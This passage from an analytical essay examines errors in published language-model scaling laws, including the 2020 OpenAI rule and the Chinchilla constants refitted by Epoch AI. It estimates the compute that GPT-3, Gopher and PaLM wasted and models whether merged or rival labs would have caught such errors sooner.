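All these percentages depend on the constants in the refitted law. GPT-3's waste is 58 percent with DeepMind's own constants before rounding and 66 percent with the rounded ones it printed. Epoch AI's fit is better supported and gives a lower figure, but it excludes five unusual runs. Besiroglu and colleagues also printed constants for all 245 runs, which reduce GPT-3's waste to 18 percent and show how much the answer depends on a few runs. Those constants deserve little weight, because B has a standard error about five times its value and the printed α and β imply a size exponent of 0.57, not the 0.512 given in the same table.

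Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit compatible with a best ratio of anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOPs and above. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the 2020 rule extended from GPT-3 would waste about 55 percent of the compute if the best ratio were 4, and about 90 percent if it were 40. The range of 55 to 90 percent is if anything too narrow, because it keeps the two exponents fixed.

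Extrapolation adds a further risk, because DeepMind's largest budget in Approach 2 was 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, about a hundredth of GPT-3's and less than a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's. The formula also fits badly when a model has very little text for its size. For example, the five excluded runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were unusually high. The imagined model with 5.8 trillion parameters would have 0.19 tokens per parameter, so if those high losses are typical of such low ratios, the formula understates how wasteful that model would be.

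The one direct test at large scale also suggests that the formula may understate how much compute Gopher wasted. The formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a drop of 1.3 percent. In the test, Chinchilla's loss per byte was at least 2.7 percent lower than Gopher's on each of the 19 parts of the Pile, and 3.5 percent lower on the part taken from ordinary web pages. Chinchilla's better optimizer and higher numerical precision account for some of the difference, and the test texts differ from the training data, so the comparison can't establish whether Gopher wasted more than 50 percent of its compute, or how much more.

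Not all of the waste is OpenAI's fault, because the labs had other reasons to build very large models, including competition and the wish to compare models trained on the same amount of text. The tables measure how far each run was from the best split. They don't show how much of the waste the rule caused, which depends on what each lab would have trained without it. The older habit of training models until the loss almost stopped falling could also waste compute.

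### Published estimates of the gain

Other researchers have expressed the same comparison as a gain, the factor by which better scaling reduces the compute needed for a given loss. A gain of 2 means that 50 percent of the compute was wasted, and a gain of 4 means 75 percent. The figures above correspond to gains of 1.6 for GPT-3, 2.0 for Gopher and 2.9 for Megatron-Turing NLG.

Ho and colleagues estimated that Chinchilla scaling reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and by a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM. For each compute budget, they found the best split between model size and training data under the 2020 and 2022 loss formulas, then calculated how much compute Chinchilla scaling would need to match the loss under the older approach. In their main analysis, which was separate, they fitted more than 200 evaluations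 of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates a gain of 4 for PaLM, more than twice what the refitted law gives. For PaLM's actual training run, DeepMind's published constants give a gain of 3.6, close to the paper's estimate, while the refitted constants give 1.7. The faulty fit favors smaller models, so it makes large ones look worse than they are and exaggerates the benefit of abandoning the 2020 rule. The paper came out in March 2024, a month before Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who both worked on it, published the corrected constants with Epoch AI.

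Ho and colleagues also seem to have used a milder version of that rule. They observe that GPT-3 and PaLM were close to what OpenAI's scaling laws recommended. This fits the 2020 formula for loss in terms of model size N and data D. Minimizing that loss for a fixed compute budget gives an optimal model size that grows with compute to the power 0.095/(0.076 + 0.095) = 0.56. The rule with an exponent of 0.73 recommends 310 billion parameters for GPT-3's budget and about 1.4 trillion for PaLM's, far more than either model had.

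Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, did use the 0.73 exponent. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula was true, calculated the loss of models sized by the 2020 rule, and derived a gain for any budget C:

gain = 1.85 × 10^-20 × C × (28737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

The bracketed terms are the size and data penalties under the 2020 rule. The formula gives 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, which they take as a typical budget for notable models in 2023.

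Two changes lower this figure. Replacing the printed constants with Epoch AI's, while keeping the same model size, reduces it to 2.3. Halving the compute budget before applying OpenAI's rule reduces it further, to about 1.5. The halving is needed because Kaplan and colleagues stated the rule in terms of C_min, which is half the actual compute of a run at their recommended batch size. Gundlach and colleagues insert the whole budget as C_min, which suits a lab that uses very small batches but, at the recommended batch size, makes each model 1.7 times larger than the rule prescribes.

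| Run | Gain with DeepMind's printed constants | Gain with Epoch AI's constants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, as trained | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| PaLM, as trained | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the 2020 rule as Gundlach and colleagues read it | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the 2020 rule at the recommended batch size | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The difference grows sharply at larger budgets. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the formula from Gundlach and colleagues gives a gain of 84, compared with 12 for the exact 2020 rule under the refitted law and 5 for the version extended from GPT-3. They also offer a simpler power law for budgets of roughly 10^23 FLOPs and above, but at 10^23 FLOPs it gives a gain of 3.0, while their full formula gives 7.3.

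Their main result hardly depends on any of this. They estimate that better methods made training 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They divide this into factors of 352 for replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with transformers scaled by the 2020 rule, 3.7 for Chinchilla scaling, and 2.6 for everything else. They obtained the 352 by using the same gain formula to adjust their measurements of well-scaled transformers downwards, so a smaller gain from Chinchilla scaling would raise the transformer's share and leave the total unchanged. With a gain of 1.5 instead of 3.7, Chinchilla scaling would account for about 5 percent of the progress on a logarithmic scale, down from 16 percent.

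Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that some improvements are worth more at larger compute budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this as conclusively shown, but suggests that researchers may have found these improvements because they were scaling up compute. Chinchilla scaling fits that suggestion, and its value grows with compute regardless of the faulty constants. A lab that stayed near 10^20 FLOPs would have gained almost nothing from it and had little reason to look for an error in the 2020 rule.

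## Whether one organization would have caught the errors

A single organization would probably have discovered that the 2020 rule was wrong, because following it wasted money, but the discovery might have taken years longer. It would have been less likely to find the fitting error in the Chinchilla paper or the mistaken explanation of OpenAI's error, since neither cost DeepMind much money. Nobody can test these judgments directly. They rest on what each correction required and on how people inside the labs behaved.

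### What each correction required

| Correction | What the correctors used | Why they looked |
|---|---|---|
| The 2020 rule | Over 400 new runs, most with larger models than OpenAI's | DeepMind was planning another large model |
| The explanation of the 2020 error | About 900 small runs (Porian and colleagues); published formulas (Pearce and Song) | They wanted to know why two careful studies disagreed |
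| The Approach 3 constants | One figure in DeepMind's PDF | Epoch AI relied on the constants in its own work |
| The parameter counts | DeepMind's published list of model dimensions | They wanted to know whether the Chinchilla rule was still reliable |
| The parabola bias | Simulated losses, with no training runs | Many labs had adopted the method |
| The mixture-of-experts cutoffs | Over 100 new runs of different lengths | The Warsaw team was studying smaller experts |

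In every row, the lab that made the error already had what the correctors used or could easily have produced it. OpenAI had enough computing power to train GPT-3, so it could have done a few hundred more small runs. DeepMind had the original losses and the fitting code, and its engineers knew how many attention matrices their models contained.

Checking was also inexpensive. One full set of runs in Porian and colleagues' experiments took 3.0 × 10^20 FLOPs, which would cost about $340 at the H100 rental prices in the previous section. Small models use these chips inefficiently, so the real cost would be several times higher, but any of these labs could have afforded it.

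The labs mostly had no reason to look for these errors. DeepMind's refit was the only correction that a company's next big training run depended on. Porian and colleagues accepted that the Chinchilla rule worked better and asked whether the old result came from the model design, the training setup, the data or the analysis. They hoped the answer would help people predict scaling correctly. A university group can get credit for publishing such an answer, but a company that already has a better rule gains little from knowing exactly why the old one failed.

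### What OpenAI's staff noticed

There appears to be no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic found the error before DeepMind published its refit. Kaplan and other former OpenAI researchers had founded Anthropic in 2021.

The closest thing to testimony comes from Diogo Almeida, who worked on optimizing language models at OpenAI at the time. He wrote in a mid-2026 blog post that the original scaling law was wrong because of a bug. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), an essay on the history of these revisions, Almeida admits he missed the problem too and asks for a corrective note on the 2020 paper.

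Wallstreetcn's Chinese news article about the post, *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, adds that Almeida and others vaguely sensed that something was wrong. OpenAI had stated that its results hardly depended on the learning rate schedule, which was technically correct for a fixed number of training tokens. The schedule also looked so carefully chosen that nobody thought to question it.

Both accounts are secondhand, and the Wallstreetcn article is sensational. It repeats a claim that French models reach a given level of grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than English ones, which *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* traced to a reader's comment under a blog post. But both accounts say that Almeida missed the error, and people rarely invent such admissions. If they are right, a specialist in the subject at the company that had the raw data did not see the error, though his colleagues may have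 seen more than he did.

According to Wallstreetcn, Almeida's post attributes the error to the fixed number of tokens and the decay of the learning rate. That is close to the explanation DeepMind gave in 2022, which Porian and colleagues had tested and rejected two years before the post. Almeida had been at OpenAI, but that experience was evidently not enough to identify the cause without running the experiment.

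The lack of evidence proves little about what OpenAI knew. If an employee had found the error in 2021, the company could have trained its next model more cheaply and would have had a commercial reason to keep the finding secret.

### Why outsiders succeeded

DeepMind overturned the rule using its own code, text and hardware. Its researchers counted embeddings and trained larger models than OpenAI had, which removed much of the error, though they did not understand this at the time. A second team inside OpenAI would probably have started from the company's existing code and kept its way of counting parameters, its warmup and its batch size. OpenAI's other scaling study of 2020 did keep the counting method and a long warmup.

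Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI did not have DeepMind's code, which probably helped them. They wrote their own program from the equation printed in DeepMind's paper, so they avoided the averaging step that had made DeepMind's search stop early. Anyone who had rerun DeepMind's program on DeepMind's data would have got the same wrong constants and might have reported a successful replication.

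The replicators also used a different optimizer, BFGS instead of DeepMind's L-BFGS, when they refitted the formula to thousands of random samples. They found that BFGS came very close to the minimum without a large grid of starting points. This gave them a realistic error range to compare with DeepMind's very narrow one.

The PDF contained enough data to show that something was wrong, but not what had caused it. A statistical test on the reconstructed runs rejects even DeepMind's unrounded constants. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance is below 10^-48.

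### What insiders could do

DeepMind's experience with Gopher, however, is a good argument that one organization would have caught the errors. DeepMind trained the model the old way, saw it fall short of the expected trend, and changed its approach within months without an outsider pointing out the problem. Several of the same people did the work. A merged organization would have had the same reason to investigate, and more money at stake if it had pooled several labs' budgets.

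DeepMind's refit supports both views, because DeepMind was an insider on Gopher but an outsider on OpenAI's rule. It replaced the rule it had borrowed from OpenAI but did not correct its own Approach 3 constants in the 25 months before outside researchers questioned them. One possible reason is that people examine a competitor's results more critically than their own. A simpler one is financial, since the 2020 rule had wasted about half of Gopher's compute and the faulty constants had wasted almost nothing.

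Insiders investigate errors much faster than outsiders once they decide to look. One of the people who made the fitting error confirmed its cause within a month of the first version of Epoch AI's paper. Nobody outside DeepMind has established whether its models had a fifth attention matrix, but one of its engineers could check by opening a configuration file.

Rivalry did not guarantee independence either. Five teams trained the giant models of 2020 and 2021, and all of them could have refitted the law, but only one published a refit within 26 months. Researchers who used DeepMind's constants were no more suspicious. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the constants had been used in theoretical explanations of scaling and in studies of how to divide compute between training and use. Having many users did not help catch the errors as long as they all took the constants from the same source.

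*Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* goes further and argues that any team running OpenAI's study under 2020's conditions would have obtained the same biased curve. Porian and colleagues reproduced the error just by copying OpenAI's settings, which supports this claim. But another team might have chosen different settings. Only two years later, DeepMind's researchers studied the same general type of model and made choices different enough to get a different answer.

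The published record also favours outsiders, regardless of their skill, because errors that a lab fixes in a draft never appear in print. The public sees mainly the errors that internal checks missed, so even a lab that catches nearly all of its mistakes would seem to depend on other people. This weakens any count of who corrected whom, but each of these errors did get past the people who made it.

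### PaLM and the sister lab

Google's PaLM is a test case for how a finding spreads within one company. Google introduced the model in April 2022, days after DeepMind's Chinchilla paper appeared. Google's research division and DeepMind were then separate laboratories under the same parent company, Alphabet.

PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs to train, five times as much as Gopher. According to Epoch AI's refitted law, Google wasted about 42 percent of this compute, or 1.05 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is nearly as much as the total wasted on the five earlier giant models. Google's own corporate group had just discovered how to avoid this waste.

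DeepMind must have had its main results before it committed more compute to Chinchilla than it had spent on Gopher, so some people at Alphabet knew of them well before the paper came out. They may not have told the PaLM team, or may have told it too late to change the model. Nobody has published when Google fixed PaLM's size or when DeepMind first shared its new fit, and those dates would settle the question.

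PaLM's amount of training text gives a faint hint about whether one organization would have caught the errors. If Google had scaled up from GPT-3 by the 2020 rule, PaLM's compute budget would have given a model with about 790 billion parameters and 525 billion tokens. Google instead chose 540 billion parameters and roughly 780 billion tokens, which was some way towards DeepMind's answer. It may have heard of DeepMind's result, had doubts of its own or been unable in practice to train a larger model.

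The two labs had the same owner, but the finding still did not reach Google's largest run in time. Google's planners may have learned of it from the published paper, as OpenAI's and Microsoft's did. In a merged project, a single management with one list of planned runs would have had more reason to pass the news on. The two labs later merged, but even a merged organization would need a rule that, before a run begins, whoever is measuring the scaling law reports to whoever is choosing the next model's size.

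### What a longer delay would have cost

Suppose that spending on training starts at 1 unit and triples every year, and that a faulty rule governs all of it. An error that lasts two years affects 1 + 3 = 4 units of spending, and one that lasts four years affects 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40. Doubling the delay from two years to four therefore multiplies the affected spending by ten. After n years the total is (3^n − 1)/2, and the latest year accounts for about two thirds of it.

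With the 2020 rule, waste would have grown even faster than spending, because a larger run wastes a larger share of its budget. The table assumes one run a year at a constant price per FLOP, starting with GPT-3. Later model sizes follow OpenAI's exponent of 0.73, and the waste figures come from Epoch AI's refitted law.

| Year | Spending | Share wasted | Spending wasted | Wasted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
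| 1 | 1 | 39% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 51% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 61% | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 27 | 71% | 19.1 | 26.5 |

Following the rule for four years would waste about 14 times as much as following it for two. DeepMind's refit corrected the real error after a little over two years, before most of the four-year waste would have occurred.

How much a second or third team shortens the delay depends on whether it shares the assumptions behind the error. Say that a team has a one in four chance each year of finding the error, that it publishes at once, and that everyone switches to the better rule the following year. With one team, the first year's spending is always exposed, the second year's is exposed with probability 0.75, the third year's with probability 0.75², and so on:

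1 + 0.75 × 3 + 0.75² × 9 + 0.75³ × 27 ≈ 19.7

Four fully independent teams all miss the error in a given year with probability 0.75^4, or 32 percent. If the teams share the faulty assumption completely, either all of them notice the error or none do, so they do no better than one team. The last row of the next table is the average of these two cases, assuming that half of all errors come from something the teams have in common.

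| Who is checking | Chance that the error lasts beyond four years | Expected spending under the error, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 32% | 19.7 |
| Four independent teams | 1% | 3.7 |
| Four teams, half of their errors shared | 16% | 11.7 |

If the four teams share half of their errors, they lose half of their advantage. Because spending triples each year in this model, the expected exposure also rises each year unless the annual chance of discovery is more than two thirds. Four independent teams only just exceed that threshold, with a 68 percent chance.

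A chance of one in four is probably too high. Five teams published one correction of the 2020 rule in 26 months, or about eleven team-years. At a chance of one in eleven, the expected exposure is 31 units with one team and 16 with four independent teams. A rate based on a single event is little better than a guess, but it suggests that a few rivals shorten the delay without making a quick correction certain.

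Assuming a constant chance of discovery overstates the longest delays, because a lab that is wasting 70 percent of its budget gets plenty of hints, such as a smaller model that does unexpectedly well after extra training. The lab will probably train such models anyway, since they are cheaper to run. These hints would be much weaker for an error like the faulty Approach 3 constants, which wastes less and pushes labs towards smaller models.

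### The price of rival fits

Separate labs that each measure the same law duplicate work, but this takes little compute compared with what a bad rule wastes. DeepSeek trained about ten models at each of eight compute budgets, the largest being 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. If the budgets were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, one fit took about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOPs, or $5,000 of chip rental at the previous section's prices. OpenAI wasted 28 times as much compute as that on GPT-3.

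A scaling law meant for very large models has to be fitted to larger runs. If DeepMind trained ten model sizes at each of the nine budgets in Approach 2, it used about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, or 11 percent of Gopher's training compute. According to the refitted law, Gopher's training alone wasted more than four times that amount. Researchers' time is harder to estimate and may well be the scarcer resource, since few people know how to do this work.

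Merging the rivals into one organization would have saved compute only if that organization had spent less in total or found the error sooner. Five teams each made the same mistake and trained an oversized model. One organization might have trained only one such model, but presumably with their combined budget of about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOPs. If it had put all of that into one run, extended from GPT-3 by the 2020 rule, it would have wasted about 59 percent, compared with 53 percent for the five separate runs.

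Five runs also provide more information than one, but four of these models were trained on nearly the same number of tokens, so the field learned less from the duplication than it could have. If one of those labs had trained a model with a third of the parameters on three times as much text, the result would have exposed the error without a scaling law.

### Substitutes inside a merged project

A merged project could have a second team estimate its scaling laws separately, and past errors suggest what that team would have to do differently. Porian and colleagues used their own model design and text, but they reproduced OpenAI's error, as they intended, by copying its settings. To catch that kind of error, the second team would have to choose its own warmup, batch size and way of counting parameters. The early stopping in Approach 3 was a software fault, so catching it required separate code,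 but not different data or a different formula. Neither precaution would expose an error in the formula itself, so the team would also have to try other equations.

Two teams that write their own code can still agree on a wrong result if both use the same public optimization library with its default settings. Mlodozeniec and Frei write that researchers have put a lot of effort into designing and training test runs but have treated the final fitting stage as routine. Their search with guaranteed bounds reduces the risk of such a shared error.

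Disagreement between two competent teams is also useful. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits to the same runs can give very different forecasts. With a single team, a project's planners would see one of these forecasts and might take it for the only answer. If two teams' forecasts differed, the planners would know they needed more or larger runs before committing the main budget.

Releasing the data from test runs is another substitute for rival fits and takes little effort, but it works only when the mistake is in the analysis. With OpenAI's raw measurements, a reader in 2020 could have added the missing compute for the output layer and removed a large part of the error. Reanalysis could not have corrected the errors from the warmup and the batch size, because they were in the training runs themselves.

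Released data also lets people look for errors that nobody suspected at the time. Researchers have reused the reconstructed Chinchilla runs to test the parameter counts, the parabola method and the uniqueness of the fit, without having to train 400 models. A merged project could keep its runs private and still share them with all of its own researchers, but it would lose readers like those at Epoch AI, who were interested in the constants for reasons unrelated to training a model.

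What outside auditors can check depends on the data they can see. When OpenAI published losses for 13 models, Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham measured the recent acceleration within two days and discussed what further data would help interpret it. An auditor who saw the size, training text and compute of every test run could refit the whole law. Some auditors may already see more than the public. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains loss figures for the company's models, though Calvin says he has no inside information.

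None of these arrangements by itself creates a motive to look for errors. A second team would report to the managers who had approved the first team's rule, and it would compete for the same chips. A merged project could partly address these problems by requiring a separate written estimate of the best model size before approving any large run, and by giving auditors their own budget for test runs. Both measures would cost little compared with the runs they protect, but a project in a hurry could drop them, whereas it could not stop a rival from checking.

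### Corrections that nobody announces

Rival labs can help one another only if they publish, and the corrections of 2022 to 2026 depended on unusual openness. OpenAI described its settings in enough detail for others to copy them, DeepMind put every point of its scatter plot into a readable file, and Meta published a graph of its test runs for Llama 3.

Labs now share much less about pretraining. Kaplan says they rarely share loss data like that released by OpenAI in November 2026. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for making a real sacrifice and called on Anthropic, Google and others to do the same. Anthropic published its own curve four days later. So one company's openness can still lead a rival to share some information, at least when both want shared safety standards.

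A lab that finds a better way to split its compute budget between model size and training text has a strong reason to keep it secret. If DeepMind had not published its refit in 2022, it could have trained better models for the same money while its competitors went on building oversized ones. Outsiders would have seen that Chinchilla was good without knowing why, unless DeepMind had disclosed the model's size and amount of training text.

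In the worked example, suppose four labs split the spending equally and each has a one in four chance per year of finding the error, but keeps its discovery private. Each discovery then protects only a quarter of the spending. The expected exposure is 19.7 units out of 40, the same as with one team, so in this model secrecy removes the whole advantage of having rivals, even though the labs run four sets of fits. A merged project would do better if its four internal teams were truly independent and shared their results, with an expected exposure of 3.7 units.

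Even secretive labs leak some information. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them, and a competitor can sometimes guess a model's size from how fast it runs and what it costs to use. Four secretive labs would therefore probably correct an error sooner than one isolated team, but later than four labs that publish.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the labs' current scaling laws are right. If no corrections are published, the laws could be sound, each lab could have privately fixed its own, or all the labs could share a mistake. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 do not settle this, because they don't show how either company divides its compute budget.
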